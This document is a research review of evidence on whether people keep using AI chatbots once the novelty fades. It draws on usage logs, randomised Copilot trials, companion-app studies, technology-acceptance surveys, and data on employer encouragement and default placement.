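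How often people use a product is a better test for social media than for chatbots. People need to check a messaging app often because their friends may have written, but they need a chatbot only when they have something to ask. Someone who plans the week's meals with a chatbot every Sunday has found a lasting use for it. Weekly use is a sign of mild interest, but if it continues for a year, novelty is unlikely to be the reason.

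Published retention figures for ChatGPT differ widely. Tech Rundown's *Sam Altman's Venture Math Problem*, a newsletter, puts monthly retention at 90%, ahead of YouTube's 85%, without naming a measurement firm. This figure and the 56% could both be true of the same month if the 56% covers new users and the 90% covers everyone. For example, if a chatbot has 1,000 established users, 95% of whom return the next month, and 100 new users, 56% of whom return, then 1,006 of the 1,100 return, or 91%.

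The venture capital firm a16z uses the term "AI tourists" for people who sign up for a product and leave after a couple of months, and it advises companies to measure retention from the third month instead of the start. If 100 people sign up, with 60 left in the third month and 54 after a year, retention is 54% from sign-up but 90% from the third month. The higher figure may help a company predict its income, but it excludes the 40 people who left early, who are the most likely to have signed up out of curiosity.

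Asking current users when they started gives a rough estimate of how many people stay. In a survey by PYMNTS, a business news and research company, 61% of people who used generative AI at work had used the technology for at least a year, and 12% had started in the past six months. The survey covers only current users, so the estimate depends on how the total number of users changed. If there were 100 users a year ago and 100 now, 61 of the original 100 would have stayed. If the total had grown to 125, 76 of the original 100 would have stayed (61% of 125).

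AI use has generally been growing, so 61% is probably a minimum for people who use AI at work. Some of them may have kept using it because their employers expected them to.

### Voice assistants and older chatbots

Before chatbots, many people tried voice assistants out of curiosity. Long and colleagues cite research in which smart speakers lost their appeal. One likely reason is that people couldn't tell what the speakers could do. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) mentions research in which users struggled to discover this without a menu or other visual cues. Such users may settle on music and timers and stop trying anything else.

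Chatbots have a similar weakness, since they start with an empty text box. But traditional voice assistants failed at requests outside their limited set of commands, which discouraged people from experimenting. A chatbot gives a plausible answer to almost anything, so people are more likely to find new uses for it. The decline of smart speakers is therefore weak evidence that people will lose interest in chatbots.

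Studies of chatbots from before ChatGPT are a closer comparison for companionship. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) summarises a 2021 study in which 118 people had seven five-minute conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks. They liked it less as time went on, told it less about themselves and didn't come to see it as a friend. Another study followed 28 new users of the companion app Replika for 12 weeks and found that their relationships with it developed gradually. The studies differed in both technology and participants. Mitsuku's users were following a researcher's instructions, while Replika's had started using it before the study began.

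### Following people through their conversations

Chat histories can show how each person's use changes over time. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. The company's records didn't show when someone had started, so the researchers left out everyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months and treated the rest as new.

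Most people used Copilot on only a few days, so a simple random sample would have contained few regular users. The researchers instead picked about 250 people who had used it on one day, 250 who had used it on two days, and so on up to 50 or more days. About half the sample had therefore used Copilot on at least 26 days, far more than is typical. The researchers then divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last.

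People used chatbots for roughly 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject in the last quarter than in the first, as one would expect if they tried various things out of curiosity and kept the ones that worked. They changed little in other respects. For example, their sentences became 6% to 10% longer.

Copilot's users as a group changed much more. Simple factual questions fell from 62% of conversations to 49%, and requests to write something rose from 6% to 12%. Most of the change came from newcomers who used Copilot differently from the start, rather than from people learning to use it for harder tasks. Heavy users also differed from light users in their earliest conversations, so they hadn't simply started like everyone else and become keener.

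Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on WildChat, the public collection of donated chats. They found that people who used the service on 25 days or fewer widened their range of uses, while the most active users showed no clear change. The contrast may be due to who used each service or how the researchers identified users.

Copilot was a free product for the general public, although these records cover only its English version. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers. Their requests most resembled those of Copilot's heaviest users. Even WildChat's least active users used it for programming in 14.5% of conversations, compared with 5.1% for Copilot's. Some of WildChat's "conversations" were automated requests sent by programs.

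WildChat is also poor for measuring retention because it identifies people only by a scrambled version of their internet address. After removing addresses that many people seemed to share, Hicke and Tomlinson had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, or about 1.4 each. Some people must have tried the service once and left, but others came back from a different address and looked like new users. If two people shared an address, their combined tasks would look like one person's widening interests.

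### Early variety and later use

Zhu and colleagues used about 140,000 WildChat conversations from 7,955 people in 2023 and 2024 to study how people's early behaviour relates to how long they keep using the chatbot. They separated what people asked for from how they worded it. In "please write a story about a dog", the story is the request and "please" is part of the wording.

People soon settled on a few ways of wording their requests but kept bringing new ones. For users with at least ten conversations spread over at least 15 days, the researchers fitted these curves, where *i* is the number of conversations so far:

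- kinds of request ≈ 0.645*i* + 0.898
- kinds of wording ≈ 1.004 ln(*i* + 0.768) + 0.450

After 20 conversations, the average person had made about 14 kinds of request but used only three or four kinds of wording. The number of kinds of request had not levelled off, which suggests that people were not running out of things to ask.

This can be consistent with the narrowing among Copilot users, because someone can do fewer kinds of task in a given week and still add a new one now and then. Hicke and Tomlinson also used broad categories such as "translation" and "travel", while Zhu and colleagues counted a request as new if its meaning differed enough from all earlier ones. A person who asked for a sonnet one week and a wedding speech the next might count as doing the same thing in the first study and something new in the second.

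People who varied their wording more in their first few conversations kept using the service longer. Zhu and colleagues measured variety by converting each piece of wording into a list of numbers and calculating the distance between the lists, with 0 for identical wording. They fitted the model log *T* = β₀ + β₁*d* + error, where *T* is how many more days a person used the service and *d* is the average distance between the wordings in their first few conversations. For the first five conversations, β₁ was 5.70, so an increase of 0.01 in *d* went with 5.9% longer use (*e*^0.057 ≈ 1.059). An increase of 0.01 is small, since a user's successive wordings typically differed by about 0.1.

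A simple novelty explanation predicts roughly the opposite, because people who play around most at the start should get bored first. But the study doesn't show that experimenting makes people stay. Someone with many different needs would have reasons both to vary their wording and to come back. Timing could matter too, since a person who has five conversations in one afternoon will probably word them alike and may never return, while someone who spreads five over a month is already a returning user. The study also left out everyone with three or fewer conversations, so it provides little evidence about the people who gave up soonest.

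A new model may renew people's curiosity. When 246 of these users switched from GPT-3.5 to the more capable GPT-4, their wording became about as varied as a new user's. Companies release new models often, so some long-standing users may have repeated small novelty effects. The study measured how people wrote, not how much they used the service, so it doesn't show whether a new model also brings people back.

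### Experiments and companions

In the study by Long and colleagues, 12 scientists and engineers found their writing tool more useful once they were used to it, which took about four sessions. Their average rating of its usefulness rose from 5.47 out of 7 before that point to 6.32 afterwards. The researchers call this a rise of 12.1% because they divide the increase by the seven points of the scale. Divided by the original rating, the increase is 15.5%.

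Most of the improvement came from participants learning to edit the tool's instructions to suit their own work, which a newcomer wouldn't know how to do. This is good evidence that a tool can become more useful as its novelty fades, but it isn't evidence about whether people choose to keep using one, because the participants had agreed to complete ten sessions.

Guingrich and Graziano checked what people did after their experiment ended. They recruited 183 people online and randomly assigned them to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Participants received pay and bonuses for taking part, and both groups averaged 6.6 days a week. Four weeks after the experiment ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey.

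| | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Carried on after the experiment | 14 (22%) | 40 (62%) |
| Still going four weeks later | 6 (9%) | 26 (40%) |

The difference in how many people continued is too large to be due to chance. Three weeks of daily practice wasn't enough to make most people keep talking to a companion. But these people hadn't sought one out, and some may have already played the word games, which were popular. The result is also weak evidence about general chatbots, which people mostly use for practical tasks.

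People who choose a companion chatbot for themselves are much more likely to keep using it. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Of the 439 who answered again about a year later, 331 (75%) were still using it.

The true share could be much lower, because people who lose interest in an app may also lose interest in surveys about it. It would be 28% (331 of 1,182) if everyone who didn't answer had quit, and 91% if none of them had. All participants were already users when the study began, so it left out anyone who had tried Character.AI briefly and quit before then. But even 28% after a year is three times the share of the Replika group who were still using that app after four weeks.

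Heavier use of Character.AI at the start predicted staying with it, and each standard deviation increase in intensity of use nearly doubled the odds that someone still used it a year later. Using it mainly for companionship or telling it personal things made no clear difference to whether people stayed. Interest in companionship didn't fade among those who did stay, as the number who described a companion-like relationship rose from 173 to 217.

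### Which users and uses show fading interest

Interest fades most clearly among people who never used chatbots much, such as the early app users who left within a month and the people who talked to Replika because researchers asked them to. Regular users look different almost from the beginning, and the evidence that they lose interest is weak. Both sides of the argument in 2023 could therefore cite real examples, because many people who tried ChatGPT did leave, while others found a use for it in their first few weeks and kept using it.

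Light users of chatbots aren't always drawn by novelty, however. The topics Hicke and Tomlinson recorded for light and heavy users of Copilot suggest that many light users had ordinary needs that came up only occasionally.

| Subject | Share of conversations, people active on 1–10 days | Share of conversations, people active on 26 days or more |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% |
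| Professional writing | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Small talk and questions about the chatbot | 2.4% | 1.5% |

Even light users rarely made small talk or asked about the chatbot itself, which are the most likely signs of use for novelty. They asked about travel more often. Most people plan a trip only a few times a year, so someone who used Copilot for that could easily stop appearing in a six-month record and still come back to plan the next holiday.

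People who were active on Copilot for more than ten days made fewer pictures as time went on, which fits the idea that image generation depends partly on novelty. The heaviest users also made less small talk and asked for more writing. These changes were small, but many people may have changed in opposite directions that cancelled out in the averages.

People may also become less willing to hand over personal tasks to AI. An abstract published by the podcast network WRKdefined describes a study that questioned more than 1,000 Americans up to six times over ten months. Their willingness to delegate tasks to AI and share information with it fell, especially for activities that mattered to them personally, but stayed fairly steady for professional writing. *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction*, from the German research institute IWM, appears to describe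 the same panel. The panel shrank from 1,007 people to 434, so the later answers come from the minority who kept taking part.

People can become less willing to delegate personal tasks to chatbots without using them less in private life. For example, someone who no longer wants a chatbot to write a letter to a friend may still ask it how to word an apology. While the panel ran, from late 2024 to mid-2025, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work was rising, and people were increasingly asking for information and advice instead of finished text.

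## What turns trial into habit

Some people try a chatbot a few times and stop, while others start using it regularly. Most models explain this difference by the user's own beliefs and feelings. They mostly leave out employers, default settings and other people, which can also keep someone using a chatbot.

### Three models of why people use technology

In 1989 Fred Davis, an American information systems researcher, proposed the technology acceptance model. It starts from two beliefs, that a tool helps with what one wants to do (perceived usefulness) and that using it takes little effort (perceived ease of use). In the model, both beliefs improve a person's attitude to the tool, which leads them to intend to use it and then to use it. Ease also makes a tool seem more useful. *Understanding factors influencing AI adoption in education*, which combined 17 studies, found direct and indirect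 links of this kind for AI tools.

Davis was thinking of software for work. In 2012 Viswanath Venkatesh and two co-authors published UTAUT2, the second version of the "unified theory of acceptance and use of technology". This broader model, designed for consumers, has seven predictors.

| Predictor | What it would mean for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | It helps me get things done (close to Davis's usefulness) |
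| Effort expectancy | It is easy to use |
| Social influence | People whose opinion I value think I should use it |
| Facilitating conditions | I have the device, knowledge and help I need |
| Hedonic motivation | It is fun |
| Price value | It is worth what it costs |
| Habit | Using it has become automatic |

In this model, habit can lead people to use a chatbot without forming a new intention each time. Enjoyment is the predictor closest to novelty, but the model doesn't separate people who enjoy a chatbot because it is new from people who simply like it.

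Anol Bhattacherjee's expectation-confirmation model, from 2001, covers only what happens after people have started using a tool. As *The impact of coercive, normative, and mimetic Stress* (2026), a study of Chinese teachers, describes it, people compare their experience of the tool with what they expected. If it meets their expectations, they find it more useful and feel more satisfied, and both make them want to continue. The same passable letter to the council may therefore delight someone who expected nonsense from a chatbot, while someone who expected a brilliant lawyer may give up.

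This model allows for a novelty effect. Long and colleagues noted that people expect less of a tool while it is new, so some early satisfaction may come from low expectations. That satisfaction would fall as people expected more, unless they also found the tool more useful.

### Habit as a response to a situation

In psychology, a habit forms when people repeat an action in the same situation and like the result, until the situation itself prompts the action. A student might ask a chatbot to summarise the week's reading one Sunday evening. After enough Sundays, sitting down with the laptop is enough to make the student open the chatbot. Frequent use can involve little habit, as when an accountant asks a chatbot ten questions a day but considers each time whether it is the right tool.

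A habit should continue for a while when the results get worse, because the person is no longer judging them. It should also weaken when the situation changes, even if the person's opinion of the tool stays the same. Half of the chatbot users in Rainie and Anderson's survey had abandoned a chatbot that performed badly, so many users don't fit the first pattern. They may still have kept the habit of asking a chatbot and only switched chatbots.

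People need a reason other than habit to start using a chatbot and to keep using it until doing so becomes automatic. Novelty could be that reason if it lasted long enough. But repetition alone doesn't seem to be enough to form a habit, since most people in Guingrich and Graziano's experiment stopped talking to Replika after three weeks of almost daily use.

### What surveys of chatbot users found

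Most tests of these models use a single questionnaire, in which people rate statements such as "using ChatGPT is fun" and say how strongly they intend to use it. Researchers then estimate how well each rating predicts intention when the others stay the same. They usually report the result as a standardised coefficient. A coefficient of 0.3 for enjoyment means that people who score one standard deviation higher on enjoyment score, on average, 0.3 standard deviations higher on intention, if their other ratings are the same.

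The ranking of usefulness, enjoyment and habit varies between surveys. In *Generative artificial intelligence adoption among Generation Z students in Turkish higher education*, Küçük and Çalışkan (2026) surveyed 346 students at one university. Enjoyment was the strongest predictor (coefficient 0.322), followed by usefulness and then habit. Conrad and Nuebel surveyed 506 German upper secondary pupils for *Learners' Acceptance of ChatGPT in School* and found that all three were strong predictors. But in *What factors affect the adoption intention and actual use*, a study of 361 Pakistani students, habit had a negative coefficient.

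It is more likely that the predictors overlap than that a habit of using ChatGPT makes someone less willing to use it. Students with a strong habit probably also find ChatGPT useful and fun, and once the calculation accounts for those two factors, the remaining differences in habit may be mostly noise.

A meta-analysis of 27 studies, covering 33,833 college students, found that intending to use generative AI had a correlation of 0.39 with expecting it to be useful and 0.58 with having a favourable attitude towards it. Squaring these figures shows that expected usefulness accounts for about 15% of the variation in intentions, and attitude for about a third. The higher figure for attitude isn't surprising, because liking the idea of using something is close to intending to use it.

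Usefulness may also affect people's intentions to use AI through their trust and attitudes, as Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026) found when they combined 40 studies in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*. *Unveiling the Drivers of ChatGPT Adoption*, another meta-analysis, found that people who enjoyed ChatGPT more, or felt more social influence, also considered it more useful. If enjoyment makes a tool seem useful, part of what survey researchers attribute to usefulness comes from enjoyment.

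Fewer studies cover continued use. Lampo (2026), in *Explaining Long-Term Engagement with Generative AI*, found that satisfaction, usefulness and habit were each associated with an intention to keep using generative AI. In a survey of 446 people in the United States, *Motivational determinants of continuance usage intention* found that those who considered ChatGPT playful and easy to use were more satisfied with it, and that more satisfied people were more likely to want to keep using it. *A meta-analysis of the quantitative studies in continuance intention*, which covered 115 studies of older information systems, lists enjoyment, satisfaction and attitude among the best predictors of the intention to continue.

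Enjoyment probably matters less to the general public than to students, since the chatbot users Pew surveyed were much more likely to say that chatbots helped their productivity than that they enjoyed them at least a fair amount.

### Why these surveys prove little about lasting use

Most of this research is about students. *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* (2026) found 151 records in a search of the 2026 literature on higher education alone. Students have essays to write and classmates to compare themselves with, so their reasons for using a chatbot may differ from those of people who aren't studying.

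A more serious problem is that most of the surveys measure intentions. People often don't do what they intend, and someone still enjoying the novelty of a chatbot will also say they plan to continue. In Humlum and Vestergaard's earlier experiment, changing workers' estimates of how much time ChatGPT could save them didn't change how much they used it, although Davis's model predicts it should.

Someone who agrees that "using ChatGPT has become a habit" is mostly reporting that they use it often, and people who use something often usually expect to keep using it. Surveys will therefore almost always find a strong link between reported habit and expected future use, whether or not familiar situations prompt people to open ChatGPT. A better test would record when and where people open a chatbot, then check whether they stop when their routine changes.

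Even with such a question, the link isn't always strong. *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026) surveyed software developers in small Italian firms, and 58.8% agreed that using generative AI had become a habit. Habit had a correlation of only 0.17 with the intention to continue, compared with 0.30 for usefulness. But the published percentages fit a sample of 17 people, which is too few to distinguish either correlation from zero.

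### Dutch students who used ChatGPT less

*A longitudinal study on artificial intelligence adoption* (Polyportis, 2024) surveyed the same people twice, which most tests of these models don't do. The participants were 222 students in the Netherlands who had already used ChatGPT for their studies. They rated statements from 1 to 7 in both surveys, which were eight months apart.

| Average rating | First survey | Eight months later |
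|---|---|---|
| Use of ChatGPT | 3.67 | 3.05 |
| Trust in it | 3.84 | 3.08 |
| Feeling in control of using it | 4.93 | 3.50 |
| Finding it creepy | 2.81 | 2.34 |

This fall in use is consistent with a novelty effect, but the largest fall was in students' sense of control, which Polyportis suggests new university rules may have caused. Some students may therefore have used chatbots less because they weren't sure they were allowed to, rather than because they had lost interest. With only two surveys, the study can't show whether use kept falling or levelled off. The second survey must have taken place in the second half of 2023, when chatbots were much less capable than they are now.

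Changes in trust were the best predictor of changes in use, with a coefficient of 0.386. Trust, creepiness and control, together with age and sex, explained about a quarter of the variation.

A negative correlation (−0.25) between use in the first survey and use in the second casts doubt on that analysis. It means that heavier users in the first survey tended to be lighter users in the second, whereas people who use something more than others normally continue to do so. The minus sign isn't a misprint, because the study's other figures are consistent only with a negative correlation. Students' answers to the two surveys may have been matched incorrectly, though random mismatches would give a correlation near zero.

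Mistakenly pairing one student's answers with another's would not change the average fall in use, because averages don't depend on how the answers are paired. But the result for trust would mean much less, because students who trust ChatGPT more also use it more at any one time. Subtracting one student's answers from another's would therefore still make changes in trust and use appear to go together.

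### Employers who encourage chatbots

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 about their chatbot use and their employer's policy. The workers were in the same 11 occupations as those in the researchers' earlier survey. About 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use and only 6% banned it. The researchers compared workers of similar age, sex and experience in the same occupation.

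| What the employer did | Had ever used a chatbot at work | Used one daily |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 7% |
| Encouraged use | 76% | 18% |
| Encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and gave training | 93% | 28% |

Many workers thus started using chatbots on their own, but few of those without employer support used one every day. Workers whose employers only encouraged them to use a chatbot were more likely to have ever used one than those who were only given a chatbot (57%) or only trained (69%), although encouragement costs almost nothing.

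These figures allow a rough estimate of how much daily use employers could account for.

1. Of the employers who encouraged chatbots, 29% also provided both a chatbot and training. If daily use was 28% in those workplaces and 18% in the other encouraging ones, the average was about 21%.
2. If daily use was 7% everywhere else, the overall rate was 0.43 × 21% + 0.57 × 7%, or about 13%.
3. Without any encouragement it would have been 7%, so employers could account for 6 of the 13 points, or a little under half.

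The same calculation for having ever used a chatbot gives about 30%. Employers may therefore matter more for making chatbot use routine than for getting people to try a chatbot.

Both estimates are probably too high, because they attribute the whole difference to the employer. Managers may encourage chatbots where staff already like them, and keen workers may be more likely to notice a policy. Humlum and Vestergaard call their comparison descriptive, but the difference remained when they accounted for workers' tasks and the firm's size, age and productivity, and when they used colleagues' reports of the policy instead of the worker's own.

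The United States has a similar gap between trying AI and using it regularly. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in August 2026, but only 32% used it a few times a week and 16% daily. These figures had grown slowly, from 52%, 30% and 15% the previous quarter. About half (49%) said their organisation had integrated AI. Daily use was 44% in technology but between 8% and 17% in most industries.

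Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* uses a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 employees to examine organisations that made AI available. In those organisations, 78% of employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI used it at least a few times a week, compared with 44% of the rest. Gallup calls manager support the strongest driver of adoption, but a survey can't establish that, because employees who use AI constantly also have more chances to find out that their manager approves.

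Older habits also keep people from using AI. In the same organisations, 46% of non-users said they preferred to keep working as they did, 43% were ethically opposed to using AI, and 39% didn't believe it could help with their work.

People who use AI at work seem to save time. In *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, Nordqvist (2026) reports on a survey of adults aged 18 to 64, in which 45.2% of those with jobs used generative AI for work in May 2026. This use took up 6.3% of all working hours. If users and non-users worked equally long, that is about 14% of a user's time, or between five and six hours in a 40-hour week. The estimated time saved was 2.2% of all hours, or about two hours a week per user. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent users also told Gallup they spent less time searching and writing,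 although most noticed no change in mental effort.

### An experiment with Microsoft Copilot

Assigning chatbot licences at random removes the doubt about whether keen workers simply end up with keen employers. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. The firms had bought a limited number of licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, a chatbot inside Outlook, Word and Teams. Each firm chose a pool of workers, some of whom were randomly given a licence. Microsoft's software recorded how often those with a licence used Copilot over about six months.

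Nine in ten used it at least once. Weekly use peaked at 55% when people first got access, fell, then held at about 37% for the last two months. The novelty effect, as defined here, was about 18 points, or a third of the peak. The researchers think training sessions and curiosity both raised use at the start.

How many people became regular users depends on what "regular" means. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the experiment, put the figure at nearly 40%. That seems to come from the 38% who used Copilot in an average week, but different people could have used it in different weeks. The later paper reports that only 1.6% used it every week.

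Using Copilot in at least half of the weeks is a more reasonable standard, and the email results imply that receiving a licence led about 36% of workers to meet it. A licence reduced the time recipients spent on email by an average of 1.29 hours a week, while the researchers estimate that regular use reduced it by 3.56 hours. They get the larger figure by dividing the smaller one by the share of workers whom the licence turned into regular users, so the share is 1.29 / 3.56.

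For roughly a third of workers, access was enough to lead to lasting use. Conditions were probably favourable, because the firms had volunteered to be early customers. But Copilot was new and less capable than today's versions, and some workers may have preferred ChatGPT, which the experiment didn't track.

The firm mattered more than the worker's earlier habits. Workers used Copilot in an average of 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and 75% at the firm with the highest. The firm explained 25.6% of the variation in use, compared with 11.8% for how workers had used email, meetings and documents before the experiment. Dillon and colleagues couldn't see why firms differed so much, but differences in training and management are plausible reasons and would fit the Danish results.

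### Defaults in search, phones and office software

Many people now come across AI without looking for it. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of American adults saw these summaries at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 65% in 2025. The share who saw them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59%. The summaries may have become more common, or people may have got better at noticing them.

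People see AI summaries without deciding to use AI. If chatbot use was still about 49% in August, as in Pew's February survey, at least 28% of adults saw summaries without using a chatbot.

Search summaries that appear by default could still lead people to choose Gemini. Someone who likes the summaries may try asking Gemini a longer question, which Google has made easy by building Gemini into its search engine and Android phones. The rapid growth in weekly Gemini use in the spring of 2026 is consistent with this. But more Gemini users told Ipsos that they had encountered it in search summaries than said they had opened it themselves, so some of the growth may come from people who saw summaries without choosing to use Gemini. Summaries could also reduce chatbot use by answering people's questions first.

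The Copilot experiment suggests that convenience alone does not make most people regular users. Microsoft had put the chatbot inside programs that people already used all day, but in a typical week most of those people did not use it. ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot even though most of its users had to visit a website or install an app. Defaults probably influence which chatbot people use more than whether they use one regularly.

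### Following others and hiding it

People may also use chatbots because those around them do, but colleagues had little effect in the Copilot experiment. The predicted share of weeks in which a worker used Copilot was only 0.65 percentage points higher if the typical share of their close colleagues (about one in eight) had a licence than if none did. Because so few colleagues had access, the experiment can't show what happens when a whole office uses a chatbot.

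Students are under more pressure, both to use AI and to hide that they use it. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) surveyed 338 university students. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did. Since the students are each other's peers, the two numbers should be roughly equal.

The researchers think students understate their own AI use out of shame. Many of the other undergraduates they asked to explain the gap mentioned shame and a fear of seeming unable to do the work. KQED, an American broadcaster, notes that students could also be overestimating their peers' use. A third of the students who use AI (30 of every 90) denied it if the estimate for peers is right, and none did if students' answers about themselves are right. The truth is probably in between. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that over 80%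 of students at one US college said they used AI for academic purposes.

The evidence is stronger that students hide AI use that breaks the rules. The Cheat Sheet's *Research*, a newsletter article, describes a list experiment that Hung Manh Nguyen and Daisaku Goto ran with nearly 1,400 undergraduates in Vietnam in May 2023. In a list experiment, a random half of the participants see a few harmless statements and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as having cheated with AI. If the averages were 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% would have cheated, though no individual would have admitted it. The study's estimate of cheating with AI was nearly three times the rate students reported when asked directly.

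People who hide their chatbot use aren't using it to impress anyone, so they probably get some practical benefit, though that benefit may be keeping up with others. In the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*, Kale says students feel they need AI to keep up, partly because they believe virtually all their peers use it. If they overestimate how common it is, some of them are responding to more pressure than their peers' actual use creates.

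Shame is probably a smaller problem in surveys of all adults, most of whom have no teacher to worry about. Only 3% of non-users in Pew's survey cited being judged as a major reason for not using chatbots, though people who hide their use wouldn't have told Pew they were users.

### How much regular use each cause could explain

Employers could directly account for perhaps a fifth of daily chatbot users in the United States. About 63% of the adults in Ipsos's July poll had jobs, and 16% of employees use AI daily at work, so about 10% of all adults do. If a little under half of them would stop without their employer's encouragement, as in the Danish estimate, employers would account for daily use by about 5% of adults, compared with the 24% who told Pew they used a chatbot daily. Including people who learned to use a chatbot at work and now use one at home would raise the figure, while excluding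 those who would use one daily at home anyway would lower it.

Defaults can explain most encounters with AI summaries, but much less of regular chatbot use. Even in the Copilot experiment, where workers had both a licence and a convenient button, only about a third became regular users as a result. There is no comparable figure for the influence of peers, whose measured effect was tiny among office workers but could be considerable among students.

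The 15% from the student surveys describes differences between people, so it shouldn't be read as usefulness's share in the same way. If every student found chatbots equally useful, usefulness would explain none of the variation in their intentions, even if all of them would stop using a chatbot they found useless.

The shares also needn't add up to 100%, because one person's use can depend on several causes. A worker may need a licence to start, a manager's approval to feel safe, and a task that the chatbot does well to continue. The worker might stop if any one of these were removed, so all of the use could be attributed to each. The worker may then open the chatbot every morning out of habit, and the original reasons would become apparent again only if the licence expired or the answers got noticeably worse.
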